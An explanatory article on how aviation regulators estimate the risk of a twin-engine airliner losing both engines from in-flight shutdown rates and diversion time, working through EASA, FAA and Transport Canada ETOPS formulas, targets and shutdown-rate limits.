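# Estimating the Risk of Losing Both Engines from Shutdown Rates and Diversion Time

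## Why regulators calculate the risk of a double engine failure

ETOPS (originally "extended-range twin-engine operational performance standards") is the set of rules that allows twin-engine airliners to fly more than 60 minutes from an adequate airport, where the aircraft can safely land and take off again at its authorized weight. Regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approve a specific combination of airframe and engine, and then separately approve the airline that wants to fly it, up to a stated number of minutes from an airport. Part of the case for approval is a short calculation of the probability of losing both engines, based on how often single engines stop in flight and how long the aircraft must then fly on the other engine.

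### Flying on one engine

A twin-engine airliner that loses an engine in cruise loses half its thrust and can no longer hold its height and speed. Its best cruising altitude with both engines running is almost always higher than the altitude it can hold on one, according to SKYbrary's *Driftdown Procedure*, an entry in an online aviation-safety reference. The crew must therefore descend. Where terrain or distance matters, they set the working engine to maximum thrust and descend as slowly as possible. When Qantas flight QF144 lost an engine between Auckland and Sydney in January 2023, it descended from 36,000 feet to 20,000. Gebicki, writing about the flight for an Australian travel site, reports that passengers noticed little more than a jolt.

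When an engine fails, the aircraft loses its thrust and also the generator, hydraulic pump and compressed air supply that it ran, so backups have to take over some of that work (SKYbrary, *Engine Failure in Cruise*, 2025). Flying lower on one engine can also expose the aircraft to icing. *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim* (DeSantis, 2013), a legal history of ETOPS, reports that this was the main objection to long overwater flights by twins from Lynn Helms, who ran the FAA in the early 1980s. He worried less about engine reliability than about a damaged twin flying through the worst icing altitudes, between 7,000 and 21,000 feet, with one engine left to power the electrics, hydraulics and avionics and to keep the ice off.

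After an engine shutdown, a twin-engine plane normally diverts unless its destination is close, and the best airport is not always the nearest. In March 2003, the crew of United Airlines flight 842, a Boeing 777 flying from Auckland to Los Angeles, shut down the right engine after warnings of low oil and then hot oil. The nearest airport was Honolulu, about three hours away. The crew checked the weather there, chose Kona instead, and landed safely after flying for 177 minutes against headwinds on the left engine alone.

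Some pilots thought no statistic could justify those 177 minutes. In 1983, when the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, was debating the limits for twins, a representative of the British Air Line Pilots Association said the idea was tantamount to allowing single-engine passenger flights over water. The comparison is partly right, because a twin that has lost an engine is one failure away from ditching, as a single-engine aircraft is for the whole crossing. But the twin is in that position only after a first failure, which most flights never have, and only until it lands. Whether that is safe enough depends on two numbers, the rate of first failures and the time the second engine must last.

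### The quantities involved

An in-flight shutdown (IFSD) happens when an engine stops, or the crew stops it, for any reason. EASA's *General Considerations*, the opening chapter of its ETOPS guidance, counts every case from the take-off decision speed (after which the crew is committed to leaving the ground) until touchdown. This includes shutdowns caused by ice, a bird entering the engine or an internal failure, as well as precautionary shutdowns like the one on flight 842. It excludes an engine that flames out but immediately relights automatically, and one that keeps running but gives too little thrust.

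Regulators quote shutdown rates per engine hour and safety targets per flight hour. For a twin-engine aircraft, these units differ by a factor of two, which is easy to overlook. A ten-hour flight counts as ten flight hours but twenty engine hours, because each engine runs for ten hours.

The IFSD rate, written r, is the number of shutdowns divided by the engine hours flown. It is usually calculated over the latest twelve months and expressed per 1,000 engine hours. In the final rule that turned its earlier ETOPS guidance into regulation, the FAA (2007) gave the example of a fleet of 100 twins, each flying ten hours a day. The fleet logs 2,000 engine hours a day, or 730,000 a year. Seven shutdowns in that year give a rate of 0.0096 per 1,000 engine hours, or just under one per 100,000 hours.

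Diversion time, t, runs from the first shutdown to a safe landing on the remaining engine. For flight 842 it was 177 minutes, or 2.95 hours. The limit printed on an approval, by contrast, is really a distance expressed in minutes, because regulators compute it at an approved one-engine cruising speed in still air. DeSantis reports that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected to this method in a 1987 study for the FAA, because strong headwinds could add 20% or more to the real time. A 20% increase would turn a 120-minute limit into 144 minutes in the air.

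Independence needs the most care. Two engine failures are independent when one does not change the chance of the other. On flight 842 a bearing failed inside the right engine, and a broken bearing in one engine does not affect the other. A shared cause is a single event that can stop both engines, such as running out of fuel. In July 1983 an Air Canada 767 left Montreal with about half the fuel it needed, after an error in converting units, and both engines stopped a short time apart. Richard Taylor, the Boeing vice president who argued the case for long-range twins, pointed out that an empty tank stops every engine on an aircraft, however many it has.

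Suppose each engine has a one in 100,000 chance of stopping in a given hour. If the engines fail independently, the chance that both stop in that hour is one in ten billion. If every cause that stops one engine also stops the other, the chance is still one in 100,000.

### From 60 minutes to beyond 180

Regulators based the earliest limits on experience with piston engines. In 1936 an American airline flying twin-engine aircraft had to show that it had landing fields at least every 100 miles along the route, according to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008). In 1953 the United States confined two- and three-engine airliners to routes within 60 minutes of an adequate airport. Jet engines proved far more reliable than piston engines. The United States exempted three-engine aircraft from the rule in 1964 but kept it for twins, with some 75-minute exceptions in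 the Caribbean from 1977.

ICAO recommended a looser limit of 90 minutes at the speed of an aircraft with all its engines running. Neither limit had much justification. When an ICAO study group looked at the 90-minute limit in 1983, it found "only guidance material without any rationale to back it up". By then Boeing's twin-engine 767 could cross oceans, and airlines wanted to fly it on those routes. It was hard to defend a limit based on a round number, or to relax it in a principled way.

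Helms had told Boeing in 1980 that it would be a cold day in hell before twins flew such routes. Boeing reportedly changed his mind by offering extra electrical power and better fire suppression in the cargo holds. In February 1985 Trans World Airlines (TWA) flew a 767 from Boston to Paris under a 75-minute exception. That May a TWA 767 became the first twin allowed to fly directly from St. Louis to Frankfurt without staying within an hour of an airport, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Moments-Milestones Old Faithful*. In June the FAA published the procedure for airlines to get approval for 120 minutes.

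The 180-minute limit followed in December 1988, and American Airlines received the first approval to operate under it in April 1989. The longer limit mattered commercially because Hawaii lies outside the 120-minute limit from the American mainland. In 2000 the FAA allowed 207 minutes in the North Pacific on days when weather or airport conditions ruled out a normal 180-minute flight. The 2007 rule allowed 240-minute approvals in some areas and set no fixed limit in certain others. ICAO has since renamed these flights extended diversion time operations (EDTO), and EASA's *Regular update of the air operations rules* proposed adding most of the ICAO standards to European law.

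The FAA reported in 2007 that engine shutdown rates had fallen to less than half their 1980s level, and that ETOPS flights by twins had grown from under 1,000 a month in 1985 to over 1,000 a day in 2004.

### Why nobody can count double failures

Regulators calculate the risk of a double engine failure because the target rate is so low that it is hard to check against the record, even with so many flights. For diversion limits beyond 180 minutes, EASA wants the loss of all thrust from independent causes to be "extremely improbable", a certification term for a failure expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

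The FAA's example fleet of 100 twins flies 365,000 hours a year, so it would need about 2,700 years to reach a billion flight hours. Worldwide ETOPS traffic of a thousand flights a day, assuming eight hours per flight, adds up to 2.9 million hours a year and would still need about 340 years.

Even a billion flight hours without a double engine failure would be weak evidence that the rate meets the target of one per billion hours, because an event that happens on average once in a billion hours has a 37% chance of not happening in any particular billion. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than the target would take about three billion hours without a single case, or roughly a thousand years at 2004 traffic levels. A decade without a case at that traffic would only rule out rates above about one in ten million flight hours, which is a hundred times the target.

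The engines would also change during such a trial, because manufacturers redesign parts and airlines change their maintenance after shutdowns. And the FAA had to decide about 120-minute flights in 1985, when it had almost no record of such flights to consult.

Single shutdowns happen much more often. The fleet that would take 2,700 years to log a billion flight hours could have seven of them in one year. Manufacturers also collect shutdown figures from every aircraft of a type, whether or not it flies over oceans, so the evidence builds up quickly. EASA considers that a new engine type's reliability becomes stable by about 100,000 engine hours. For most of the period since 1985, the FAA has asked for 250,000 engine hours on a combination of airframe and engine before judging it.

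These measurements are still rough. At a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine hours, 250,000 hours should produce five shutdowns and 100,000 hours only two, and counts that small vary a lot by chance. The problem is worse for a small airline. Ten twins flown as much as the FAA's hundred log 73,000 engine hours a year, so a single shutdown gives a rate of 0.014 per 1,000, and it stays in the twelve-month average for a year. The FAA therefore promised not to withdraw an airline's approval solely because of a high rate, and it requires the airline to investigate the cause of each shutdown. Shutdown rates can at least be measured, even if they are uncertain by a factor of two, but there are almost no double failures from independent causes to count.

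Regulators can estimate the risk of a double engine failure from single shutdowns, which are more common. To lose both engines, an aircraft must lose one and then the other before it lands. If the causes are independent, the chance of the second engine stopping during the diversion is the ordinary shutdown rate multiplied by the diversion time. At one shutdown per 100,000 engine hours, that chance is about three in 100,000 for a three-hour diversion. Multiplying it by the chance of a first shutdown gives the chance of losing both. Airlines already have the data needed to calculate both factors.

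The practice of calculating this risk is older than ETOPS. DeSantis reports that the piston airliners of 1952 had an engine failure once every 4,000 hours on average and a double failure once every 8 million hours. The second figure appears to be calculated from the first. Multiplying 4,000 by 4,000 gives 16 million, and halving that, because either engine may fail first, gives 8 million. This calculation assumes a twin with independent engines and a one-hour diversion, which is what the 60-minute rule allowed.

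This inference uses the ordinary shutdown rate for the second engine, which is valid only if the engines fail independently. If they don't, the calculation needs the probability that one engine stops given that the other has just stopped. Records of single shutdowns don't contain that probability. It could be estimated only from double failures, which are too rare to count. On the Air Canada 767, once the first engine had stopped for lack of fuel, the second was going to stop too, however reliable it had been.

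## Deriving the probability of losing both engines

If we assume for now that a twin's engines fail independently, the probability of losing both depends on the shutdown rate r and the diversion time t, and we can calculate it with a few multiplications. The European regulator's formula is based on the same reasoning but has separate shutdown rates for normal cruise and for flight on one engine.

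### Multiplying two small chances

Suppose the engines in a fleet of twin-engine aircraft shut down at a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine hours, and the aircraft are always three hours from an airport. In a billion flight hours the engines run for two billion engine hours, so they shut down 40,000 times. Each shutdown leaves an aircraft on one engine for three hours, for a total of 120,000 hours of single-engine flight. The remaining engines shut down at the same rate, two per 100,000 hours, so on average 2.4 of them stop before landing. The probability of losing both engines is therefore 2.4 in a billion per flight hour.

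The same steps in symbols are shorter. Either engine may fail first, so first shutdowns happen at a rate of 2r per flight hour. The other engine then has t hours in which to fail, and its chance of doing so is about rt. Multiplying the two gives

probability per flight hour ≈ 2r × rt = 2r²t

With r = 0.00002 and t = 3, this is 2 × 0.00002² × 3 = 0.0000000024, or 2.4 in a billion, as before.

People often make mistakes with the factor of 2 in 2r²t. Leaving it out gives half the right answer, because it counts only the cases in which one particular engine, say the left, stops first. Doubling r to get a rate per flight hour and then squaring that rate leads to 4r²t, which is twice the right answer, because only one engine is left to fail after the first shutdown.

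At one shutdown per 100,000 engine hours, the formula gives two in ten billion for a one-hour diversion, twice the earlier figure of one in ten billion for both engines stopping in the same hour. Both are correct, because the earlier figure counts only failures within the same clock hour. If one engine stops at 2:50 and the other at 3:10, the failures fall in different clock hours, but the aircraft is still in the air when the second engine stops. The formula includes such pairs, and they are as common as pairs within a single clock hour, so the result doubles.

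### The exact form

The chance rt is an approximation that would be badly wrong for a long enough diversion. At r = 0.00002, it reaches 1 after 50,000 hours, although some engines would still be running.

To get the exact value, divide the diversion into n short slices. The engine's chance of running through one slice is 1 − rt/n, and its chance of running through all of them is that number multiplied by itself n times. As the slices get shorter, the result approaches e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. The chance that the engine stops at some point in the diversion is what remains, 1 − e^(−rt). In the same way, the chance that at least one of the two engines stops during a flight of T hours is 1 − e^(−2rT). The probability of losing both, for an aircraft that is always t hours from landing, is then

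P per flight = (1 − e^(−2rT)) × (1 − e^(−rt))

For a small number x, 1 − e^(−x) equals x − x²/2 plus terms too small to matter. Using x instead therefore overstates the chance by a fraction of about x/2. On an eight-hour flight at the example's rate, 2rT is 0.00032 and rt is 0.00006. Multiplying them gives 1.92 in 100 million for the whole flight, and the exact form gives 1.9196 in 100 million, so the simple answer is about 0.02% too high.

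The approximation never understates the risk, because 1 − e^(−x) is never larger than x. A diversion would have to last about 1,000 hours for the error in the chance of a second failure to reach 1%. Even for the piston airliners of 1952, the approximation overstated that chance by only about one part in 8,000. Uncertainty in the shutdown rate matters far more. The formula squares r, so an estimate of r that is wrong by a factor of two makes the answer wrong by a factor of four.

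### Per flight hour and per flight

The example aircraft has a 2.4 in a billion chance of losing both engines per flight hour. Over an eight-hour flight, the chance is eight times that, or 19.2 in a billion (1.92 in 100 million). Both figures describe the same aircraft on the same route, so leaving out "per hour" or "per flight" can make it look eight times safer or eight times more dangerous.

There were a thousand ETOPS flights a day in 2004. With that traffic, if every flight lasted eight hours and was always three hours from an airport, independent failures would stop both engines on one of those flights about once in 140 years at the example's rate of 2.4 in a billion per flight hour. Someone who mistook that rate for the chance per flight would expect it once in 1,100 years. The opposite mistake, comparing a per-flight figure with a per-hour limit, can make an acceptable aircraft seem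 to fail. The example aircraft meets EASA's limit of three in a billion per flight hour for diversions of up to 180 minutes, but its per-flight figure of 19.2 in a billion would appear to exceed that limit by a factor of six.

Part of the confusion comes from the phrase "per hour". As MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability* points out, engineers use it loosely for both a failure rate, such as r, and the probability of an accident averaged over a flight. That average is the probability for the whole flight divided by the flight's length.

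The chance of an accident per flight is divided by the flight's length because the original target was set for a fixed number of flight hours. According to MathPages, the aim was that any one system should have less than a one in 100 chance of causing a catastrophic accident in ten million flight hours. Ten million hours contain 10,000,000/T flights of T hours each. If P is the chance of an accident per flight, then P × 10,000,000/T must be less than 1/100, so P/T must be less than one in a billion. An airline with longer flights may accept a higher chance on each one because it makes fewer flights in the same number of hours.

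Dividing by T can give odd results when the risk does not grow with the length of the flight. MathPages describes a system that is dangerous only in the first half hour, at a rate of 20 in a billion per hour. On ten-hour flights it averages one in a billion per flight hour and just meets the target. On two-hour flights it averages five in a billion and misses it, although the risk per flight is the same. If t stays the same, 2r²t does not have this problem, because a four-hour flight has half the risk of an eight-hour flight and so the same risk per hour.

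An average also hides how much the risk varies within a flight. After a first shutdown, the example aircraft loses its remaining engine at a rate of two per 100,000 hours, more than 8,000 times the average rate of losing both. The crew of United flight 842 had 177 minutes to fly on one engine before landing, and at that rate their chance of a second failure was about one in 17,000. The average of 2.4 in a billion no longer applied to them, because it includes the low probability of a first shutdown, which had already happened.

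### The European regulator's formula

The formula appears in an appendix to EASA's *AMC 20-6 rev. 2* (2010), the European guidance on ETOPS. AMC stands for "acceptable means of compliance". A manufacturer can satisfy EASA by following the guidance, or it can propose another method. For diversions of up to 180 minutes the guidance relies on an expression that ICAO developed in 1984. For longer ones it gives

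p per flight hour = 2 × Cr(T − t) × Mr·t ÷ T

The terms are as follows:

- p is the probability that both engines fail from independent causes.
- The 2 is there because either engine may fail first.
- Cr is the cruise rate, the number of shutdowns per engine hour in normal cruise. EASA puts it at half the overall rate r.
- Mr is the shutdown rate at maximum continuous thrust, the highest thrust an engine may hold without a time limit. EASA puts it at twice r.
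- T is the longest planned flight, in hours from departure to planned arrival.
- t is the diversion time in hours.

2 × Cr(T − t) is the chance that one of the engines stops during T − t hours of cruise, and Mr·t is the chance that the other engine then stops during the diversion. Their product is the probability of losing both engines on a flight, and dividing it by T gives the average probability per flight hour.

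EASA took the factors of one half and two from engine manufacturers, who presented ten years of records on large modern turbofans to working groups in Europe and the United States. The American group explains in the FAA's *Extended Range Operations with two-Engine Aircraft* (2000) that most shutdowns happen during take-off and climb, so the rate in cruise is lower. Some failures become more likely at high thrust, and maintenance mistakes, such as a badly fitted oil tube, tend to show up early in a flight.

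The doubling for maximum continuous thrust is less certain, and EASA describes it as an estimate from fleet analysis. The rate would be hard to measure from actual diversions, because every shutdown of the remaining engine would mean the loss of both engines.

EASA works through one case, a 20-hour flight on which an engine fails after ten hours and the aircraft needs another ten to reach an airport. The overall shutdown rate is 0.01 per 1,000 engine hours, so Cr is 0.005 per 1,000 and Mr is 0.02 per 1,000. The calculation runs:

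- chance of a first shutdown: 2 × 0.000005 × 10 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000
- chance that the other engine stops during the diversion: 0.00002 × 10 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000
- chance of both on one flight: 0.0001 × 0.0002 = 0.00000002, or one in 50 million
- average per flight hour: one in 50 million ÷ 20 = one in a billion

That is the figure EASA requires for these longer diversions. Omitting the final division would give an answer 20 times too high.

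The half and the doubling cancel. Half of r multiplied by twice r is r², so the formula reduces to

p per flight hour = 2r²t(T − t)/T

The probability p includes no extra margin for the strain on the remaining engine, even though Mr is twice the overall rate. The low cruise rate exactly offsets the high thrust rate, so p is the same as if both engines failed at the ordinary rate r throughout.

### Where T − t comes from

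The simplified formula is 2r²t multiplied by (T − t)/T. For the example aircraft on an eight-hour flight with three-hour diversions, that factor is 5/8, which lowers the probability from 2.4 to 1.5 in a billion per flight hour.

EASA gives no reason for the factor. Its sample case suggests that a first failure counts only if it comes in the first T − t hours, when at least t hours of the planned flight remain. Taken literally, this would leave out some risk, because one engine can stop two hours before the destination and the other an hour later.

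The factor has a better justification if the crew can also turn back to the departure airport or carry on to the destination. One hour after take-off, the aircraft is then about an hour from landing, however remote the middle of the route is. On the eight-hour flight, the time to the nearest landing rises from zero to three hours over the first three hours, stays at three for the next two, and falls back to zero over the last three. Its average over the flight is 1.875 hours, which equals t(T − t)/T, or 3 × 5 ÷ 8. This equality holds whenever t is no more than half of T.

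On this reading, EASA's formula is 2r² multiplied by the average time to a landing. The same rule also works for other assumptions about where the crew can go. The table applies this rule to an eight-hour flight at 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours.

| Where the crew can land after a first shutdown | Average hours to landing | Double failures per billion flight hours | Double failures per billion flights |
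|---|---|---|---|
| An airport that is always three hours away | 3 | 2.4 | 19.2 |
| The destination only | 4 | 3.2 | 25.6 |
| The departure airport, the destination, or another airport at most three hours away | 1.875 | 1.5 | 12 |

If a crew can land only at the destination, the MathPages calculation for several parts that must all fail during the same flight applies. For two parts that each fail 3.16 times per million hours, MathPages gives an average of one in ten billion per flight hour on a ten-hour flight. Multiplying 2r² by an average of five hours gives the same figure.

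The formula breaks down if t is more than half of T, because it then gives a lower risk for a longer diversion, and zero risk for a diversion as long as the whole flight. In still air, t should not exceed half of T if both ends of the route are usable, because one of them is always within half the flight time. EASA's sample case, a 20-hour flight with a ten-hour diversion from the middle, is exactly at that limit. For that flight length and shutdown rate, a ten-hour diversion gives the highest risk the formula can produce.

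### Whether the formula is still current

EASA's *AMC-20 Amendment 21* replaced the 2010 guidance with AMC 20-6B in April 2021. The tracked changes show only small stylistic edits around the formula, its definitions and the sample case. The new version also keeps the half and the doubling, along with the statement that they come from the last ten years of records. The American working group that saw those records reported in 2002, so the ratios probably describe engines of the 1990s.

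EASA's *General Acceptable Means of Compliance for Airworthiness of Products, Parts and Appliances* lists two later amendments, from May 2021 and January 2022, which deal with other subjects, such as ageing structures and lightning protection. EASA's *NPA 2025-12(C)* (2025) proposes changing the chapter on approving airlines and moving the maintenance appendix to another set of rules, but it would not change the appendix that contains the formula.

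### What the formula assumes

Anyone who uses the formula accepts a number of assumptions. Several concern the engines:

- The engines fail independently, except that the remaining one must work harder.
- Within each phase, an engine's chance of stopping is the same in every hour. It does not matter whether the engine is new, due for overhaul, or nine hours into a diversion at high thrust.
- Every engine of the type has the same shutdown rate, whichever aircraft it is on and whichever airline maintains it.
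- The measured rate is the true one, and it will hold for future flights.
- The cruise rate is half the overall rate and the maximum-thrust rate is twice it, for every type of engine.
- The cruise rate applies to all the time before the first shutdown, including take-off and climb. The maximum-thrust rate applies to the whole diversion, including the final descent.
- Both engines are healthy at departure, with no hidden fault waiting to appear.

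Others concern what counts as a failure:

- An engine that is still running gives enough thrust.
- The count includes the right shutdowns. Under EASA's *Annex x to ED Decision 2026/XXX/R*, a draft of new guidance, only "chargeable" shutdowns count, so somebody has to decide which ones to charge.
- A stopped engine stays stopped. Boeing's patent *Establishing availability of a two-engine aircraft for an ETOPS flight* describes a more detailed calculator, which allows for the share of shutdowns that crews cannot reverse by restarting the engine. It also works out the risk separately for climb, several parts of the cruise, and descent.
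- Crews would shut down their last engine as readily as their first. The formula applies a multiple of the overall rate, precautionary shutdowns included, to the remaining engine.

The remaining assumptions concern the flight:

- The aircraft lands within t hours of the first shutdown. The airport is open, the weather allows a landing, and headwinds do not make the journey longer than t.
- The crew can return to the departure airport or continue to the destination whenever either is closer than the diversion airport. Without this, t(T − t)/T is not the average time to a landing.
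- A single flight length T stands for all flights. EASA uses the longest planned flight, whereas the general guidance on system failures that MathPages discusses uses the average one.
- Losing both engines is equally serious wherever it happens. The formula gives the same weight to a double failure in mid-ocean as to one within gliding distance of a runway.

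## From a safety target to a permitted shutdown rate

A regulator deciding whether to approve an aircraft runs the calculation backwards, starting with the highest probability of losing both engines that it will accept and the diversion time the manufacturer wants, then solving for the shutdown rate r. The algebra is short, but it is harder to choose the starting probability and to decide what to do about a fleet whose rate is too high.

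### The European target

EASA's *AMC 20-6 rev. 2*, the 2010 guidance that contains the formula, also gives the target for diversions of up to 180 minutes. EASA starts from an early review of modern jets, which found about 0.3 fatal accidents per million flight hours from all causes. It reasons that twins on long routes should be at least as safe as other aircraft of similar technology, so it makes 0.3 per million flight hours the overall target.

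It then allots one hundredth of that total, or three in a billion per flight hour, to the complete loss of thrust from independent causes. With a thousand eight-hour flights a day, roughly the ETOPS traffic of 2004, the overall target would permit a fatal accident about every 14 months, and the allotment one from independent engine failures about every 114 years.

EASA gives no derivation for the figure of one hundredth, saying only that it divided the total "in the proportions previously considered appropriate". The general target for aircraft systems that MathPages describes also comes from dividing by a hundred, but the starting figure is stricter.

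A small share makes sense because most engine-related accidents happen in other ways. EASA lists engines that burst and throw out debris, single events that affect both engines, and crew mistakes after one engine fails. Most of these can happen on any flight, however close to an airport.

The exact share also has a limited effect on the permitted shutdown rate. Because the formula squares r, a share ten times as large would raise that rate by a factor of only 3.2.

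### Solving for the shutdown rate

Setting 2r²t equal to three in a billion and rearranging gives

r = √(0.0000000015 ÷ t)

For a three-hour diversion, the number under the square root is 0.0000000005, so r is 0.0000224 shutdowns per engine hour, or 0.022 per 1,000 engine hours. The permitted rate is 0.027 per 1,000 engine hours for a two-hour diversion and 0.039 for a one-hour diversion.

EASA plots the permitted shutdown rate as a curve, on a graph whose scale runs from 0.02 to 0.04 per 1,000. All three results fall within that range. EASA derived the curve from an expression in an ICAO working paper, AN-WP/5593 of 15 February 1984, but does not reproduce the expression. The rates calculated from 2r²t therefore rely on a reconstruction of EASA's method.

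The scale of the graph is weak evidence for the reconstructed formula, which omits the factor (T − t)/T found in EASA's formula for longer diversions. If the 1984 expression had included that factor, the permitted rate for a one-hour diversion on an eight-hour flight would be 0.041, which is off the top of the graph. The rate would fit only if the flight lasted at least 16 hours, much longer than the Atlantic crossings that airlines wanted to fly with twins in 1984.

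Canada's regulator does print its formula. In Transport Canada's *Safety Criteria for Approval of Extended Range Twin-Engine Operations (ETOPS)* (2007), the target is

10⁹ × Pe² × t ≤ 1

where Pe is the probability that an engine fails in an hour, and the billion hours represent the life of an entire fleet. In other words, a fleet should lose both engines on one of its aircraft no more than once in its life. But the formula lacks the factor of 2 for either engine failing first. Since Transport Canada measures Pe per engine hour, an aircraft that just meets the target has a probability of two in a billion per flight hour. That is still within EASA's three.

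Transport Canada adds a looser "minimum" standard, which permits four times the probability and therefore twice the shutdown rate. The tolerance allows for precautionary shutdowns, causes since corrected, and normal variation in shutdown statistics. A rate above this standard is grounds for withdrawing an approval or shortening the permitted diversion time.

| Diversion time | European limit, reconstructed (per 1,000 engine hours) | Canadian target | Canadian minimum standard |
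|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 0.039 | 0.032 | 0.063 |
| 90 minutes | 0.032 | 0.026 | 0.052 |
| 120 minutes | 0.027 | 0.022 | 0.044 |
| 180 minutes | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.036 |

The minimum standard corresponds to eight double failures per billion flight hours, nearly three times EASA's target. So two regulators with similar formulas can differ more in the tolerance they allow than in their targets.

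### Diversions beyond 180 minutes

For longer diversions, EASA uses the general certification standard of "extremely improbable", or one in a billion per flight hour, instead of a share of the accident record. This is three times as strict as the target for shorter diversions.

EASA chose a stricter target because engines had improved, and the older target assumed higher shutdown rates than those of modern engines. At 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, an aircraft that is always three hours from an airport has a probability of only 0.6 in a billion of losing both engines. If EASA had kept the target of three in a billion, its formula would have allowed 0.017 shutdowns per 1,000 hours even for a ten-hour diversion on a 20-hour flight. Airlines could then have flown much farther from land with less reliable engines than they already had. The stricter target keeps the risk closer to the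 level that ETOPS flights had reached.

EASA uses a second curve for these diversions. The FAA reports that during the American rulemaking, the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), EASA's predecessor, described the European limit as a curve falling from 0.014 shutdowns per 1,000 hours for a three-hour diversion to 0.01 for a ten-hour one.

Both ends of that curve follow from EASA's formula if the planned flight always lasts 20 hours. The ten-hour end is EASA's sample case. At the three-hour end, the formula gives 2r² × 3 × 17/20 = 5.1r², and setting that equal to one in a billion gives r = 0.0140 per 1,000 hours.

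In between, the limit is 0.0115 at five hours and 0.0105 at seven. It falls more slowly as diversion time increases because, on a flight of fixed length, a longer diversion leaves fewer hours in which the first failure counts toward the risk. The simpler formula 2r²t would give a limit of 0.0071 at ten hours, below the bottom of EASA's graph.

The two European curves do not meet at 180 minutes, so a manufacturer that wants a slightly longer diversion time must cut its shutdown rate from 0.022 to 0.014 per 1,000, even though the few extra minutes add very little risk.

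### The American limits

The FAA sets a few fixed limits instead of a curve. They are in Appendix K to its design standards for large aircraft, reproduced in the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*. A manufacturer that relies on service experience must show a twelve-month shutdown rate, across every aircraft of the type in the world, of no more than:

- 0.05 per 1,000 engine hours for diversions of up to 120 minutes
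- 0.02 for up to 180 minutes
- 0.01 for more than 180 minutes

The 180-minute limit gives the 2.4 in a billion from the earlier example, slightly below EASA's target of three in a billion. The FAA says a "relative risk model" supported this limit in its 1988 guidance. But it also says that, before ETOPS, it considered 0.02 the best rate the industry could achieve. The limit may reflect what engines could do at the time as much as any target for double failures.

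At the 120-minute limit of 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the calculated risk for a two-hour diversion is 2 × 0.00005² × 2, or ten in a billion. This is more than three times the European target and four times the risk at the American limit for 180 minutes, even though the diversion is an hour shorter.

The FAA accepts the higher rate on the condition that a manufacturer whose fleet is above 0.02 lists corrective actions that would bring it down to 0.02. The list goes into the aircraft's configuration, maintenance and procedures (CMP) document, which sets the standard an aircraft must meet to fly ETOPS. At 0.02, the probability for a two-hour diversion falls to 1.6 in a billion, about half of EASA's limit.

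Much therefore depends on whether the corrections work. Over 250,000 engine hours, a rate of 0.05 means 12 or 13 shutdowns and a rate of 0.02 means five, so the manufacturer has to argue that its changes would have prevented seven or eight of them. Only later service can confirm this engineering forecast. However, the measured rate covers the whole world fleet, including aircraft that never fly ETOPS and may not have the changes, so aircraft that do have them should be more reliable than the 0.05 rate suggests.

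American Airlines complained that the proposed rule did not specify when, or whether, the limit would fall from 0.05 to 0.02. The final rule sets no date. Once all ETOPS airlines have completed the corrections, the FAA's separate regulation on reliability after approval requires the manufacturers to work to keep the world fleet's shutdown rate at or below 0.02.

The JAA and the British Civil Aviation Authority objected that the FAA's single shutdown rate limit of 0.01 for diversions beyond 180 minutes took no account of how long the diversion was. The FAA replied that this was deliberate. At that rate, it considered the chance of losing both engines from independent causes low enough that safety work should concentrate on other risks. The permitted diversion time would then depend on whichever aircraft system reached its time limit first, such as cargo fire suppression, and nobody would have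 to reassess the engines each time a manufacturer asked for a longer time.

The FAA's limit of 0.01 per 1,000 hours is simpler than EASA's formula and stricter for most of the range of diversion times. For a four-hour diversion on a 20-hour flight, EASA's formula allows 0.0125 per 1,000 hours. The two limits meet only at ten hours. But the FAA's limit does not guarantee a probability of one in a billion on every route. An aircraft that was always ten hours from an airport, even near the start and end of the flight, would have a probability of losing both engines of two in a billion.

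The exception for 207-minute flights in the North Pacific caused a similar dispute. The JAA and the British authority wanted the limit of 0.01 to apply, because 207 minutes is more than 180. The FAA kept 0.02 because it considered these basically 180-minute operations with extra time for exceptional days. At 0.02, the risk of losing both engines with a 207-minute diversion is 2.8 in a billion. That just meets EASA's target for shorter diversions but is almost three times its limit for longer ones.

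### Separate levels for airlines

The limits in Appendix K apply to the world fleet, while a second set applies to each airline's own engines. *Amendment to the Engine Monitoring Standards for Extended Diversion Time Operations (EDTO)* (2019), a working paper China presented to the ICAO Assembly, lists this second set. The levels are 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours for diversions of up to 120 minutes, 0.03 for up to 180 minutes, and 0.02 beyond that. An airline whose rate exceeds its level must look for a common cause or a systemic fault in its ETOPS programme and report its findings to the FAA.

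The table puts both sets through 2r²t, using the longest diversion in each category and four hours for the last one.

| Approved diversion | World-fleet limit (per 1,000 engine hours) | Double failures per billion flight hours | Airline level that triggers a review | Double failures per billion flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05, then 0.02 after corrections | 10, then 1.6 | 0.05 | 10 |
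| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 2.4 | 0.03 | 5.4 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 3.2 |

Every airline level corresponds to a risk above the European target. This is not a serious inconsistency, because the levels only trigger a review and do not permit an airline to operate at those rates indefinitely. They have to be looser than the target because small fleets produce erratic rates.

An airline with ten twins, each flying ten hours a day, should expect 0.73 shutdowns a year if its engines' true shutdown rate is 0.01 per 1,000 hours. Its chance of at least one is 52%, and one is enough to put its measured rate above 0.01. It would therefore exceed a trigger set at that world-fleet limit in about half of all years, although nothing is wrong with its engines. Exceeding a trigger of 0.02 would take at least two shutdowns in a year, which has a chance of about one in six.

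### What the shutdown count includes

EASA's target concerns the loss of both engines from independent causes, but EASA counts shutdowns from all causes. Some of these do not belong in a calculation about independent failures. Including them makes r too high, so the calculation overstates the risk of two independent failures.

The same count is a poor measure of the risk from shared causes. Suppose an aircraft in the FAA's example fleet of 100 twins runs out of fuel and both engines stop. That adds two shutdowns over 730,000 engine hours, raising the fleet's rate by 0.0027 per 1,000 hours. Two precautionary shutdowns on different aircraft in different months would raise it by the same amount, although investigators would treat the two cases very differently.

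Regulators also differ on which shutdowns to leave out of the count. Transport Canada lets an airline ask it to discount a shutdown that has no bearing on ETOPS, or one whose cause the airline has dealt with. Discounting brings the count closer to the failures that matter on a long diversion, but it also gives an airline with a high rate a reason to dispute each shutdown.

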